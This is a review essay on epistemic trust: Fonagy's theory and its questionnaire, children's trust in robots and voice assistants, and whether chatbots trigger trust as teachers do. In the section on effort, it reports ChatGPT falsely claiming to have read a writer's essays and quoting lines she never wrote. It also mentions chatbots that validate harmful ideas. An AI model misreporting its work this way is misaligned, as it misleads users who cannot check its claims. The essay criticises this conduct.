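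Campbell and colleagues had predicted that trust would protect people with difficult childhoods from symptoms, but scores on their trust scale showed no such effect. Later studies found the same pattern. *Epistemic trust and associations with psychopathology* (Weiland, Taubner and colleagues, 2024) used a German translation of the questionnaire with 584 adults. *Replicability or revision?* (Schwarzer, Behringer and colleagues, 2026) used it with 567 students, mostly women, on education courses. *Development and validation of the Revised Epistemic Trust, Mistrust and Credulity Questionnaire* (Campbell, Delamain and colleagues, 2025) tested a new English version on 525 adults. The table shows how each scale correlated with symptoms of poor mental health.

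| Sample | Trust | Mistrust | Credulity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2021, first sample | −0.10 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Britain, 2021, second sample | −0.03 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Germany, 2024 (depression only) | −0.03 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Britain, 2025, revised version | −0.12 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Germany, 2026, students | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

The 2026 figures are higher partly because Schwarzer and colleagues used a method that corrects for measurement error. In every sample, trust is almost unrelated to symptoms.

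### Are there really three scales?

Researchers also disagree about whether the items measure three separate things. Even with 15 items, Campbell and colleagues got a good fit only after allowing for five pairs of items with similar wording. Weiland and colleagues had to cut three more items. In their sample, mistrust and credulity then correlated at 0.82, so people who scored high on one usually scored high on the other. But a model that merged the two fitted worse, which is some reason to treat them as separate.

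Schwarzer and colleagues tested the plain 15-item version, the adjusted British one and the 12-item German one. On an index where 1 is a perfect fit and they required 0.95, the three scored 0.81, 0.90 and 0.93. Weiland's group and Campbell's had both accepted anything above 0.90, so whether the 12-item version fits well enough depends partly on the threshold used. There were also more serious problems. The mistrust items agreed poorly with one another (a reliability of 0.42 in the 12-item version, where 0.70 is the usual minimum). When the researchers grouped the items using only the data, two credulity items and one mistrust item formed a separate group. Schwarzer and colleagues concluded that the mistrust and credulity scales can serve as rough indicators, but that nobody should rely much on the German trust scale.

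*Utilization of Mental Health Provision, Epistemic Stance and Comorbid Psychopathology*, a study of people with complex post-traumatic stress, is more favourable. It cites a representative German sample as confirming the three scales, but it too calls the mistrust scale's reliability questionable.

Campbell's group accepted much of the criticism. They wrote nine new items, dropped weak ones and settled on a revised version with 18, which fitted better than the original did in the same sample. Trust now correlated at 0.46 with feeling supported by family and friends. That is the strongest result for the trust scale so far, though someone with supportive friends has good reason to say they trust people. In *Can we trust this short scale?*, Riedl, Delamain and colleagues (2026) have since tested a six-item version in Britain.

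### Evidence from therapy and the laboratory

The theory is about what happens between a patient and a therapist, but researchers have rarely studied it in therapy. Fisher and colleagues, who include Fonagy, conceded in 2022 that little was known empirically and that no method existed for measuring epistemic trust within a therapeutic relationship. They have since published a rating system to measure it.

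The largest clinical study that Campbell's group cites followed 771 inpatients in psychosomatic rehabilitation. Patients whose distress fell the most became more trusting and less mistrustful, while those who improved least became more mistrustful and more credulous. This fits the theory, but people may also become more trusting because they feel better. The study compared changes in questionnaire scores, so it cannot show that patients improved because a therapist had understood them.

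Comparisons of patients with other people have given mixed results. Weiland and colleagues found no significant difference on any scale between 30 people in treatment for a mental disorder and 30 who were not. The patients' average trust was slightly higher (5.6 against 5.45). However, the groups were so small that only a large difference could have shown up, and most of the patients were already in long-term therapy, which might have raised their trust. In the larger sample, the 112 people who reported a recent diagnosis were more mistrustful and more credulous than the rest, but no less trusting.

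Most of this research relies on self-reports, and credulous people may not know that they are credulous. Li, Campbell and colleagues therefore measured behaviour in 273 adults aged 18 to 25 in *A laboratory task to assess epistemic mistrust* (2025). Participants pumped up balloons on a screen, earning points with each pump but losing that balloon's points if it burst. The researchers rigged the first round so that 21 of the 30 balloons burst, and told participants they were doing worse than 73% of players. An experimenter then offered advice for the second round, and participants received a higher mistrust score the further they strayed from it.

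People who strayed further from the advice also reported more mistrust on the questionnaire and more features of borderline personality disorder, a condition involving unstable relationships, emotions and sense of self. In the second study, they also reported more childhood trauma. These findings are the best reply so far to the complaint about self-report, because they tie the questionnaire to something people do, but the reply is only partial. The advice was trustworthy, so the task could detect people who wrongly rejected advice but not people who would have accepted bad advice. Someone who has just watched 21 balloons burst might also depart from the advice out of caution. The experimenters did not vary whether participants felt understood, so they did not test the central claim.

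Another behavioural test, in the 2025 study of the revised questionnaire, went less well. Participants judged whether 70 faces looked trustworthy, and their tendency to say yes correlated at only 0.11 with trust, −0.18 with mistrust and −0.02 with credulity. Campbell and colleagues had expected stronger correlations. They reply that questionnaires and behaviour usually correlate weakly, and that the result helps to separate trust in what people communicate from trust in people generally. That may be so, but a strong correlation would also have counted in the questionnaire's favour, so the face test is a poor way to find out whether the theory is wrong.

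### Does feeling understood cause trust?

Correlations cannot establish that adversity causes mistrust either. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that adults in distress may remember more of what went wrong in childhood. They reply that their proposed order of events is reasonable because childhood comes before adult symptoms, and they call for studies that follow people over time. To explain the weak results for trust, they suggest that trust is a normal state and that having more than average brings no extra benefit. They also point to an unplanned analysis of the 20% of their 2025 sample with the worst childhoods, in whom low trust was more strongly associated with borderline features. If this also holds in patients, the trust scale may have given weak results because it was tested on the wrong people.

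The questionnaire is also a flawed test of Fonagy's main idea because it measures mistrust partly by asking whether people feel misunderstood. One mistrust item is "I often feel that people do not understand what I want and need", and the sample trust item mentions someone who knows the respondent well. If a study found that people who feel misunderstood score high on mistrust, this would be partly because both measures ask about the same feeling.

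The comparison with infants is also fairly loose. Some of the infant results have been hard to repeat, and all of them concern a different kind of signal. An actress who says "Hey baby!" has recognised that there is a baby in front of her, but she has not understood anything about what it thinks. Listeners learn from a greeting that a message is for them, whereas they learn from a therapist's accurate remark that the speaker knows something about them. Fonagy treats both as recognition of the listener as an agent, but nobody has tested this analogy directly.

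Ordinary vigilance could explain why adults accept what they are told, without any special cue. A doctor who describes your pain exactly has shown that she knows about the illness and has paid attention, so you have some reason to believe her about the treatment. If her understanding is just evidence of competence and care, it should raise your trust mainly on matters where understanding you is useful, and add little to your trust in her opinion of your tax return. If it acts as a general signal that it is safe to learn, it should raise your trust on a wider range of subjects. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having the same person give advice on both medicine and taxes.

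### Understanding and accuracy

Whichever explanation is right, feeling understood is a good guide to whom to believe only if reliable people make you feel that way more often than unreliable people do. Suppose 70 of 100 advisers are reliable, and 42 of those 70 make you feel understood. If 18 of the 30 unreliable advisers do too, then 42 of the 60 who make you feel understood are reliable. That is 70%, the same as if you picked an adviser at random. But fraudsters have good reason to practise making people feel understood. If practice raises the number of unreliable advisers who can do it from 18 to 27, the figure falls to 42 out of 69, or 61%, and trusting those who make you feel understood is worse than choosing at random.

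Campbell and other colleagues of Fonagy define epistemic trust as selective, meaning that a person who has it takes into account how reliable the source is and how good the information is. By this definition, a person taken in by a sympathetic fraudster would be showing credulity rather than trust. Fisher and colleagues add that children who receive sensitive care become better at spotting misleading information. But if trust is well placed by definition, feeling understood cannot be enough to produce it, and the person must also have some way of checking the facts. The questionnaire provides no evidence of such a check. In the British data from 2021, trust and credulity were uncorrelated, so people high in trust described themselves as no harder to fool than anyone else.

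The equal success of rival therapies makes this harder for the theory. One therapist may attribute a patient's panic to a childhood loss, and another to a habit of avoiding crowds. If patients of both recover because they felt understood and began to learn from people again, some of them have probably also accepted a wrong explanation. A patient who has recovered may not mind, but the same openness would be harmful in someone about to sign a contract.

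## Do children learn more from machines that seem to have minds?

Researchers can use robots to test natural pedagogy in a way they can't with human teachers, because a robot can look a baby in the eye, greet the baby and turn towards a toy without intending to teach. If these signals are enough, babies should learn as much from the robot as from a person. If babies must also see the robot as an intentional agent, they should learn less from it until they think it has a mind.

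### Babies watching robots

In 2013 Yuko Okumura and colleagues showed 12-month-olds videos of a person or a robot turning to look at an object. The babies followed both gazes, but Okumura reports that only the person's gaze led them to process the object more thoroughly and to prefer it afterwards. In a companion experiment, 12-month-olds expected an object to appear where the person was looking, but not where the robot was looking. Çetinçelik and colleagues count this among the evidence that infants expect to learn something from a human gaze.

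The robot in those videos was silent. Okumura, Kanakogi and colleagues gave it a voice in *Can infants use robot gaze for object learning?* The 12-month-olds then paid more attention to the object the robot looked at, provided its words addressed them. They also processed the object better as the researchers added more speech of this kind and speech about the object. Non-speech sounds had no such effect, so the babies weren't just reacting to noise. A talking machine can therefore teach a baby something. The experiment doesn't show whether the robot seemed to the babies to have a mind, or whether they had simply learned in their first year that speech goes with things worth looking at.

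Eye contact seems to have less effect. In *The understanding of congruent and incongruent referential gaze in 17-month-old infants*, Manzi, Ishikawa and colleagues (2020) showed 32 infants videos of a person or a humanoid robot looking towards or away from an object and then acting on it. In some videos the person or robot first looked straight at the baby, which drew the baby's attention to the robot's face as much as to the person's. When the person looked towards the object, babies' eyes reached it about 0.4 seconds sooner than when the person looked away, but the direction of the robot's gaze made no reliable difference. Manzi and colleagues suggest that babies first recognise a possible partner and then judge whether it is an agent, and that these babies recognised the robot as a possible partner but not as an agent.

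They suggest that babies may have a response to gaze that works only for humans, or may just have had no experience of robots. An experiment by Andrew Meltzoff, described in Scientific American, favours the second explanation. Some 18-month-olds watched an adult play an imitation game with a robot, while others saw the same robot standing still. When the robot later turned towards a toy, 13 of the 16 babies who had watched the game followed its gaze, compared with 3 of the 16 who had not. The second group had never seen the robot move, so the movement may have mattered more than the game. Following a gaze is also a weak sign of learning, as Okumura's experiment with a silent robot showed.

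Older children still infer less from a robot's gaze than from a person's. Manzi, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Preschoolers attribute preferences in response to human but not robot gaze*, showed 58 Italian children aged three to five a person and a robot, each looking at one of two objects, and asked which object the person and the robot each preferred. The children thought the person preferred whichever object the person was looking at, but did not think the same of the robot. Children who attributed more mental states to the person were also better at working out what the person preferred. Neither the person's gaze nor the robot's changed which object the children themselves liked.

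This hardly counts as a failure, since the robot had no preferences to detect. In the Neuroscience News article *Children Read Intent in Human Eyes but Not in Robots*, Antonella Marchetti, who coordinated the study, said that robots would need words, gestures and back-and-forth interaction to communicate with children. Cynthia Breazeal and colleagues had already tested a similar idea. In their experiment, described in the editorial *Language Development in the Digital Age*, two robots told three- to five-year-olds about unfamiliar animals. The children remembered what they heard and were more receptive to the robot whose movements responded more closely to their own behaviour. Contingent responding is one of Csibra and Gergely's ostensive cues, and it seems to lose less of its effect than gaze does when it comes from a machine instead of a person.

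### Four robots that differ only in description

Talking, moving robots differ from silent, still ones in many ways besides how much of a mind they seem to have. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, avoided this problem by changing only what children believed about the robots. In three studies, they showed 287 American children aged six to nine pictures of small humanoid robots that were identical except for their colour, and described each one differently. One robot could think, which meant it could figure out how to do things, remember, make choices and talk to others. Another could feel emotions, such as happiness and love, and knew what was nice and what was mean. A third had bodily sensations, including hunger, pain and tiredness. The fourth, a control, could do none of the things a child can do.

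In the first study, 95 children rated how much they would like to learn from each robot, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot"). Children could have assumed from the descriptions that a robot with emotions could also think, so in the second study, with 96 children, the researchers also explained what each robot could not do and checked that the children had understood. They registered their plan for this study in advance and added a question about how smart each robot was. The table gives the average ratings.

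| Robot described as having | Want to learn from it, first study | Want to learn from it, second study | Smart | Nice | Want to be friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought | 2.25 | 2.02 | 2.28 | 1.94 | 2.03 |
| Emotions | 2.07 | 1.62 | 1.51 | 2.45 | 1.98 |
| Bodily sensations | 1.86 | 1.51 | 1.34 | 2.02 | 1.75 |
| None of these | 1.27 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.56 | 1.27 |

(The last three columns come from the second study.)

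Children wanted to learn more from any robot with some kind of mind than from the control. Among the robots with minds, the first study found a reliable preference only for the thinking robot over the one with bodily sensations. Once the descriptions were clearer, children also preferred to learn from the thinking robot over the emotional one. Children thought the emotional robot was the nicest, but it was not their preferred teacher.

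In the second study, the robot with bodily sensations scored 0.52 points above the control, about half of the thinking robot's lead of 1.03, even though children knew that it could not understand anything. This is surprising because feeling hungry doesn't make a robot better qualified to teach. Children may have rated it higher because it seemed more like them, since they rated all three robots with minds as about equally similar to themselves and much more similar than the control. Or the control may have put them off because it could do nothing. The effect seems to fade with age. In the first study, children aged nine and over were no keener to learn from the robot with bodily sensations than from the control, while the appeal of the thinking robot held steady.

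In the third study, 96 other children chose between robots. Half heard two robots give an unfamiliar object different made-up names, such as "modi" and "toma", and decided what it was called. The rest heard that the robots had given different numbers of stickers, toys or cookies to children who had none, and chose which robot to copy. Every child made nine choices, three for each pairing of the thinking, emotional and bodily robots.

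When the subject was names, children aged seven and a half and over chose the thinking robot over the emotional one more often than chance, with an estimated probability above 63%. When the subject was sharing, children of all ages showed no preference between the two. From the age of eight and a half, children also preferred the thinking robot to the one with bodily sensations, whatever the subject. They chose the emotional robot and the one with bodily sensations about equally often when offered that pair. By about eight, then, children distinguish between the two dimensions of mind attribution, intelligence and experience, when they pick a teacher. They give intelligence more weight on questions of fact, as adults seem to when judging ChatGPT.

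The result on sharing is less informative. The researchers did not tell children how much each robot had given, to avoid steering them towards a number, so children were agreeing to copy an amount they did not know. In this study, the researchers also went back to the looser descriptions from the first one and did not check that children had understood them.

The larger problem is that the thinking robot also sounded more competent. A child who hears that a robot can remember things and figure things out has good reason to believe the names it gives, whether or not the child thinks it intends to teach. To separate competence from agency, a study would need a robot that thinks for itself but knows very little, and another that knows a great deal but has no thoughts of its own. The studies also can't show whether children trust robots too much, because the names were invented and neither robot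 was wrong. They only measure whom children believe.

### What children do about mistakes

To test how children respond to errors, psychologists usually have someone name familiar objects, such as a hairbrush and a teddy bear, correctly or incorrectly. That person then gives made-up names to unfamiliar objects, and the researchers record whether the child accepts the names.

Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025), in *Living in a digital ecology*, introduced 180 Chinese preschoolers (average age just over four) to a voice assistant, a robot or a human who had got familiar names either right or wrong. The children judged whether to trust the robots and voice assistants by their track records, but they trusted the humans in general, even those who had got the names wrong.

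Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more*, studied 120 Singaporean children aged three to five and found the same leniency only in the younger ones, who trusted an inaccurate human more than an inaccurate robot. Older children treated the two alike. Children of every age trusted accurate robots and accurate humans equally. Xiaoqian Li suggested in Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans* that children rely more on signs of reliability as they grow, and the researchers think younger children may depend more on who the informant is.

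In *People Do Not Always Know Best* (2023), Anna-Elisabeth Baumann and colleagues showed Canadian children a humanoid robot that named familiar objects correctly and a human who named them incorrectly. Both then named new objects, and the children chose whose names to accept. Three-year-olds chose the robot's and the human's about equally often. Five-year-olds preferred the robot's, even though they knew that it had mechanical insides. The results were the same when the researchers replaced the humanoid with Cozmo, a robot that does not look human. Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026) also removed speech in *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*. Three-year-olds noticed which informant was accurate but hesitated to side with a competent robot against an incompetent human. Five-year-olds sided with the robot, although they had little reason to think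 it was an agent.

For the youngest children, however, seeing a machine as an agent may affect whether its accuracy matters. *What makes a good robot teacher?* (Young, 2020) describes two experiments by Kimberly Brink and Henry Wellman. In one, 60 three-year-olds watched two humanoid robots answer a woman's questions, one correctly and one incorrectly. The children preferred to learn new names from the accurate robot, and those who believed more strongly that the robots could think and make decisions were more likely to favour it. In the other, 47 three-year-olds saw two faceless machines that "spoke" in the same robotic voice when a hand pulled a string. These children could tell which machine had been accurate but did not consistently trust it afterwards.

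A three-year-old may see a talking toy that produces the wrong word as broken or silly, but a robot that answers wrongly as ignorant. Only the robot's mistake would be a reason to doubt its next answer. In signal detection terms, belief in the robots' agency went with better discrimination between good and bad sources, not with a general readiness to accept more. This is the section's most encouraging result for anyone who hopes that children could learn more from a machine without also accepting more of its errors. But Brink and Wellman measured beliefs about agency rather than changing them, and the robots differed from the machines on strings in more than their faces, since the robots had also held a conversation with someone.

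### A partner that starts getting it wrong

Those experiments mostly test children on new names once the informant has a track record. *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) tracked trust as it rose and fell. In the study, 168 American children aged four to seven played an online guessing game with a partner shown in recorded videos, either a young woman or a humanoid robot. In each of eight rounds, the partner suggested one of three names for an unfamiliar object, the child chose a name, and the game revealed the answer. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four.

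In the first round, before children knew anything about their partner, about 61% accepted the woman's suggestion and 62% accepted the robot's, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. In the round after the partner's first error, between 57% and 68% still followed its suggestion, depending on the version of the game. One round later, after a second error, no more than 43% did. Children did not trust the robot more or less than the woman overall.

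The researchers also varied how the partner reacted to its own mistakes. Some admitted the mistake, others admitted it and apologised, and the rest pointed at the child and laughed about having given the wrong answer. After two errors, children were less likely to follow a partner who laughed than either of the others, and only 7% followed the woman who had laughed. Children who had a laughing partner were also more likely to say that it had meant harm. Crediting a source with intentions can evidently make a child more suspicious, as the theory of epistemic vigilance predicts.

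Six- and seven-year-olds were less trusting than younger children throughout the game, even while the partner was right. But they were more forgiving of a robot that apologised than of a woman who did the same, with odds of accepting its suggestion about three times as high. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that children of this age hear a person's apology as good manners and a robot's as sincere. If so, designers could easily exploit older children's trust, since they can make any machine apologise. However, the estimate is very imprecise, with a true ratio that could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 10, and the researchers had planned a different analysis.

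After the game, children answered questions about what their partner could do. Those who believed that the robot knew the answers to a lot of questions trusted it more, but those who believed that it could think or tell good from bad did not. These questions separated competence from agency, which Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi's descriptions could not do. The result suggests that children favored their thinking robot because they expected it to know things.

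### Alexa against the teacher

Children may also trust a machine because it is a familiar and useful tool, whatever they think about its mind. Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, asked 310 American children aged four to six whether they would rather ask the voice assistant they knew best (Alexa, Siri or Google) or a human about science. For 143 children the human was another child, and for 167 it was a teacher. Both groups preferred the voice assistant.

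The researchers then read out an explanation from each source. One was informative, for example that fish take in water through their gills and get oxygen from it, and the other was circular, such as that fish breathe under the water and do not live or move around on land. Children usually preferred the voice assistant's explanation. When the other source was a child, they chose the voice assistant about as often whether its explanations were informative or circular. When the other source was a teacher, children were somewhat more likely to side with whichever source gave the informative explanations. But when asked which of these two was better at answering science questions, children favoured the voice assistant if it had been the informative one and split evenly if the teacher had.

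Haber and colleagues suggest that children may treat voice assistants as quick, convenient tools and judge their explanations less critically than people's. That would be over-trust that doesn't depend on children thinking the assistant has a mind. But the study compared a voice assistant the children knew with a teacher who was a stranger in a photograph. An adult read all the explanations aloud, so no child heard the device speak. To measure trust, the researchers asked children whether they liked what one source or the other had said, but a child can like an explanation without believing it. In an earlier study that Haber and colleagues cite, about 30 children aged five and six preferred to ask a voice assistant rather than a person, but were no more likely to believe its answers.

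### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in children's ages. Around three, children trust people when in doubt and are reluctant to side with a machine against a person. By five, most trust whoever has been right, even a robot that doesn't look human or speak. From about seven and a half, they also consider what kind of mind a robot has and whether it suits the subject. In Haber and colleagues' experiment, children preferred the voice assistant to the teacher overall, but six-year-olds favoured the teacher more than four-year-olds did.

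Task design explains some of the rest. Geng's team and Li and Yow gave each child a single informant, whom the child could believe or not. Baumann and colleagues made children choose between a robot and a human, so a five-year-old who picked the robot may have been avoiding the human who had just got every name wrong. The three-year-olds' even split is equally ambiguous, because guessing would also have produced it. PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* describes another such choice in which children favored the robot, but cautions that they watched videos and that the novelty of robots may have swayed them. Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2020), in *Shall I Trust You?*, had preschool and school-age children play with a human or a robot in person and found no substantial difference in trust.

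Different measures may also explain why Brink and Wellman found that belief in agency mattered and Flanagan and colleagues did not. Brink and Wellman recorded whether three-year-olds preferred the better of two robots, while Flanagan and colleagues recorded how often older children accepted one robot's suggestions. Believing that a robot has agency could help a three-year-old choose the better source without making a six-year-old more likely to accept suggestions in general.

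On present evidence, young children learn more from a machine that talks and responds than from one that only looks at them, and older children prefer to learn from a robot they believe can think. There is only weak evidence that they prefer it because it seems to be an agent rather than because it seems to know more. None of these experiments found that children accept more errors from a machine because they think it has a mind. The leniency they did find was mostly towards humans. The exception is that six- and seven-year-olds were more forgiving of the apologetic robot than of the apologetic woman, so humanlike behaviour may sometimes make children more lenient towards a machine too.

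### From scripted robots to chatbots

Word-learning tasks isolate a child's trust in the source well. No child knows beforehand what a "toma" is, so a child who accepts the name is relying on the source. For the same reason, the tasks can't test whether children notice implausible answers. A child who asks a chatbot why it rains already knows something about clouds, and could catch some errors without knowing how accurate the chatbot has been.

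The mistakes in these tasks are also unusually easy to see. A child can quickly notice that an informant calls a hairbrush by the wrong name every time. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time and a child checks four of its answers, as many as the partner got right in Flanagan's game, the chance that all four are correct is 0.95⁴, or 81%. About four out of five children would therefore find no mistakes and might reasonably stop checking. Five-year-olds are good at using a source's record, but this offers little protection when the source is usually right. Children at home also usually get no signal, such as a buzzer, when an answer is wrong.

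Children also need to know where a claim came from before they can apply what they know about the source. In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026) told 37 children aged six to ten that half of a set of texts and pictures came from a teacher and half from a "SmartBot". The children identified the source correctly 49% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 59% for adults. Nearly all the children (95%) understood that the SmartBot was not alive, so mistaking it for a person does not explain their difficulty.

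Direct questions about trust are also hard to interpret, because children may not mean the same thing by the word as researchers do. Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, had 115 learners aged 8 to 18 build chatbots. Some of the younger ones deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, reasoning that a chatbot should do what its maker built it to do. A child who reasons like this could rate a chatbot as highly trustworthy without believing what it says.

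Studies of real chatbots have so far concentrated on other questions. Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, reviewed 35 studies published between 2022 and 2025 and found that children humanise chatbots that have a humanlike persona, adapt their help to the child or offer companionship. Chatbots in the form of fantasy characters had the same effect, so a human appearance isn't necessary. Jayathilake and Ma group the consequences under five headings, including the social ties children form and the human reasons they give for a conversation breaking down. None of the five covers whether children believe false answers. The reasons children give for breakdowns could matter for over-trust, though, if children who excuse a chatbot's lapse as a human one go on believing the chatbot.

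Some young people seem to use AI uncritically. A nine-year-old in the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *When AI Gets It Wrong and What Children Can Learn From It* (2025) assumed that homework done by AI "won't have any wrong answers", and worried only about missing the practice. In *The Illusion of Understanding*, Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) watched 63 French pupils aged 14 and 15 use an early version of ChatGPT on six science problems. The pupils failed to notice when its explanations were vague and often stopped without asking a follow-up question. When they judged a suggested question to be poor, they used it anyway in 76% of cases. Pupils with more positive attitudes to AI used it less well.

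That looks like over-reliance, but the pupils might have been just as passive with a search engine or a textbook, and Abdelghani and colleagues did not ask whether the pupils saw ChatGPT as an agent. Researchers have been slow to compare chatbots with human sources. In 2025, *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots* (Sneller and Girouard-Hallam) described a planned study in which 216 children aged 7 to 14 would judge the reliability of answers to health questions from a human or a chatbot. To learn whether seeming to have a mind matters, researchers would also have to give some of those children a reason to think that the chatbot has one, as Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi did with pictures of robots.

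## Can a chatbot set off the same response as a human teacher?

The robots in the experiments with children followed a script. A chatbot composes its own replies, which contain many of the signals that Csibra, Gergely and Fonagy think make people ready to learn. Other signals need a face or a body, which most chatbots lack. How much this matters depends on whether the signals work automatically or only on people who believe somebody is trying to tell them something.

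### Which signals a chatbot gives

| Signal | Text chatbot | Voice chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that respond to what the user just said | Yes | Yes |
| "You" and the user's name | Yes | Yes |
| Memory of earlier conversations | If the system stores them | If the system stores them |
| Paraphrase of the user's feelings | Yes | Yes |
| Warm tone of voice | No | Yes |
| Eye contact | No | Only with an animated face |
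| Shared bodily rhythm | No | Only in the timing of speech |
| Effort | Can claim it but not show it | Can claim it but not show it |
| Repair after a misunderstanding | Can apologise and correct itself | Can apologise and correct itself |

A contingent reply has to be timely and add something new. *Meaning as mentalization* (Forgács, 2024) describes an experiment by Tauzin and Gergely in which infants of ten and a half months watched entities that beeped at each other. The infants treated the entities as agents with preferences if they exchanged varied tones, but not if they copied each other exactly. ELIZA, the chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s to parody a psychotherapist, often just repeated what users said or asked how it made them feel. Current chatbots pick up the user's point and add to it, which is much closer to the varied exchanges in the experiment.

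According to Fonagy's theory, paraphrasing feelings matters most for adults, and chatbots are good at it. Yirmiya and Fonagy (2025), in *Mentalizing Without a Mind*, cite studies in which AI-generated replies made people feel more heard and understood than replies from people without professional training. But participants rated identical replies as more reliable and better attuned to their feelings when they believed a human, rather than AI, had written them.

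Bodily rhythm is harder for a chatbot to replace. People who get on well tend to coordinate their movements and even their physiology, and Yirmiya and Fonagy think this helps patients feel safe enough to trust a therapist. They describe research in which mothers were stressed, for example by hearing a baby cry, before playing with their own infants. Trained observers saw nothing unusual in these mothers' behavior, but their infants became more distressed than the infants of unstressed mothers. This is evidence that babies pick up signals too subtle for adult observers to see, but it doesn't show that adults need such signals to learn. Yirmiya and Fonagy expect the gap between chatbots and human therapists to narrow, because cameras can already detect changes in blood flow and fleeting facial expressions that a therapist would miss.

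They see effort as a more lasting difference. A therapist's time and energy are limited, so spending them on a patient shows commitment, whereas a chatbot answers immediately and can answer thousands of other people as well. In one study they cite, people in emotionally difficult situations were willing to wait much longer for a human's reply, even though they could have had an AI's at once.

A chatbot can claim to have made an effort that it hasn't made. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe how the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT in 2025 to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT promised to read them as an editor would, then called the first one "stunning" without having retrieved it. When Guinzburg asked whether it was really reading her work, it replied that it was reading "every word" and quoted lines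 she had never written. She could catch the error because she knew her own essays, but a user asking about an unfamiliar contract or medical report would not have that knowledge.

Repair is the most disputed row of the table. Therapists sometimes misunderstand a patient, notice, and correct the misunderstanding. Yirmiya and Fonagy think this strengthens epistemic trust. In their view, a chatbot can't do the same, because its misreading is a mechanical error and not one mind's failure to understand another. But a user who gets a quick apology and a better answer may not experience the difference.

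### Trigger or inference?

On one reading of natural pedagogy, signals such as hearing one's name and getting a fitting reply automatically make a person more open to learning, whatever they believe about the speaker. People similarly flinch at a loud bang in a film even though they know it is harmless. A chatbot that gives enough of the right signals should then have the same effect as a teacher, even on a software engineer who knows how it works.

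On the other reading, signals such as a greeting or an accurate paraphrase are evidence that the speaker wants to inform the listener, and the listener becomes receptive after drawing that conclusion. Someone who is sure that a chatbot wants nothing would have no reason to conclude this, however warm the replies.

Researchers have had trouble choosing between these readings partly because "communicative intention" has two meanings. Forgács points out that it can refer to a speaker's intention to communicate at all or to the particular meaning the speaker wants to get across. Csibra and Gergely's signals can work almost like a code for the intention to communicate, so a baby could recognise that a message is coming without working out anyone's thoughts. Other psychologists believe that even this requires some mentalizing. In the account of communication that Forgács summarises, believing what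 a speaker wants to tell you is a further step after understanding it.

A signal could therefore make people feel that a message is for them without making them accept it. This weak version of the trigger reading is quite plausible for chatbots, since a reply to your own question is hard to read as addressed to someone else. Explaining over-trust would require a stronger version, in which the signal also lowers vigilance. The infant experiments give that version little support, because babies often followed a gaze without learning anything from it.

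Fonagy's extension to adults fits the inference reading better, because feeling understood involves a conclusion about another mind. Yirmiya and Fonagy cite an experiment in which users led to see an AI as benevolent trusted it more than those led to see it as manipulative or as having no intentions. If trust were purely an automatic response, all the groups would have trusted the AI equally. But an automatic response and a belief could both contribute, so the experiment doesn't rule out an automatic response.

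### What a chatbot intends and what users think it intends

Under the inference reading, a chatbot's effect on a user depends on what the user believes about its intentions, not on whether it has any. A user who thinks a chatbot wants to help him may follow its advice even if it has no such intention. How the chatbot actually works still matters, because it determines whether the user's trust is well placed.

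Users' beliefs are hard to measure because people often talk as if machines had minds without meaning it. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, calls such talk ironic and contrasts it with sincere claims, which people would stand by if asked. Similarly, readers can worry about a character in a novel without thinking that she exists. Some chatbot users have the same attitude, some sincerely think the chatbot has a mind, and others may not know whether they mean it.

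Surveys suggest that sincere belief in a chatbot's mind is fairly common. Shevlin cites a Collective Intelligence Project survey of more than 3,000 people in 70 countries, in which about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious. Gradual changes in tone and unprompted questions seemed to persuade them more than expressions of empathy did. If so, contingent behaviour does more than kind words to make a chatbot seem to have a mind. But the survey asked about consciousness, not about whether the chatbot wanted to inform anyone.

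### Can people have epistemic trust in an AI?

Yirmiya and Fonagy argue that an AI can't provide the basis for authentic epistemic trust. In therapy, they say, such trust requires the patient to see the therapist as authentic and reliable, which they think can't be separated from the therapist's being human. They also stress that understanding has to be mutual. A patient learns to mentalize partly by wondering what the therapist is thinking, and they see little to gain from wondering the same about a language model.

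Yirmiya and Fonagy nevertheless think that AI can exploit people's credulity, a danger they call epistemic exploitation. A chatbot that mirrors and validates everything might strengthen harmful ideas in trauma survivors who are both mistrustful and credulous. They also warn that a chatbot's conversational style can affect users even when the chatbot says it has no feelings.

These two claims seem to depend on different readings of the theory. If trust requires believing that the speaker is human, telling users they are talking to a machine should protect them. But if the style works despite the disclaimer, it is acting more like a trigger. Yirmiya and Fonagy could reply that people differ, and they do suggest that those who struggle to tell real from simulated understanding are most at risk. That reply is reasonable, but it is a prediction their paper doesn't test, since the paper offers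 an argument and a review of other people's research.

The word "authentic" also makes the first claim hard to test. If trust is authentic only when the source has a mind, trust in an AI is inauthentic by definition, even if its users learn exactly what a therapist's patients learn. More usefully, Yirmiya and Fonagy ask whether trust formed with an AI carries over to relationships with people. Researchers could test that by following users for several months and asking whether they had become more willing to learn from friends and colleagues.

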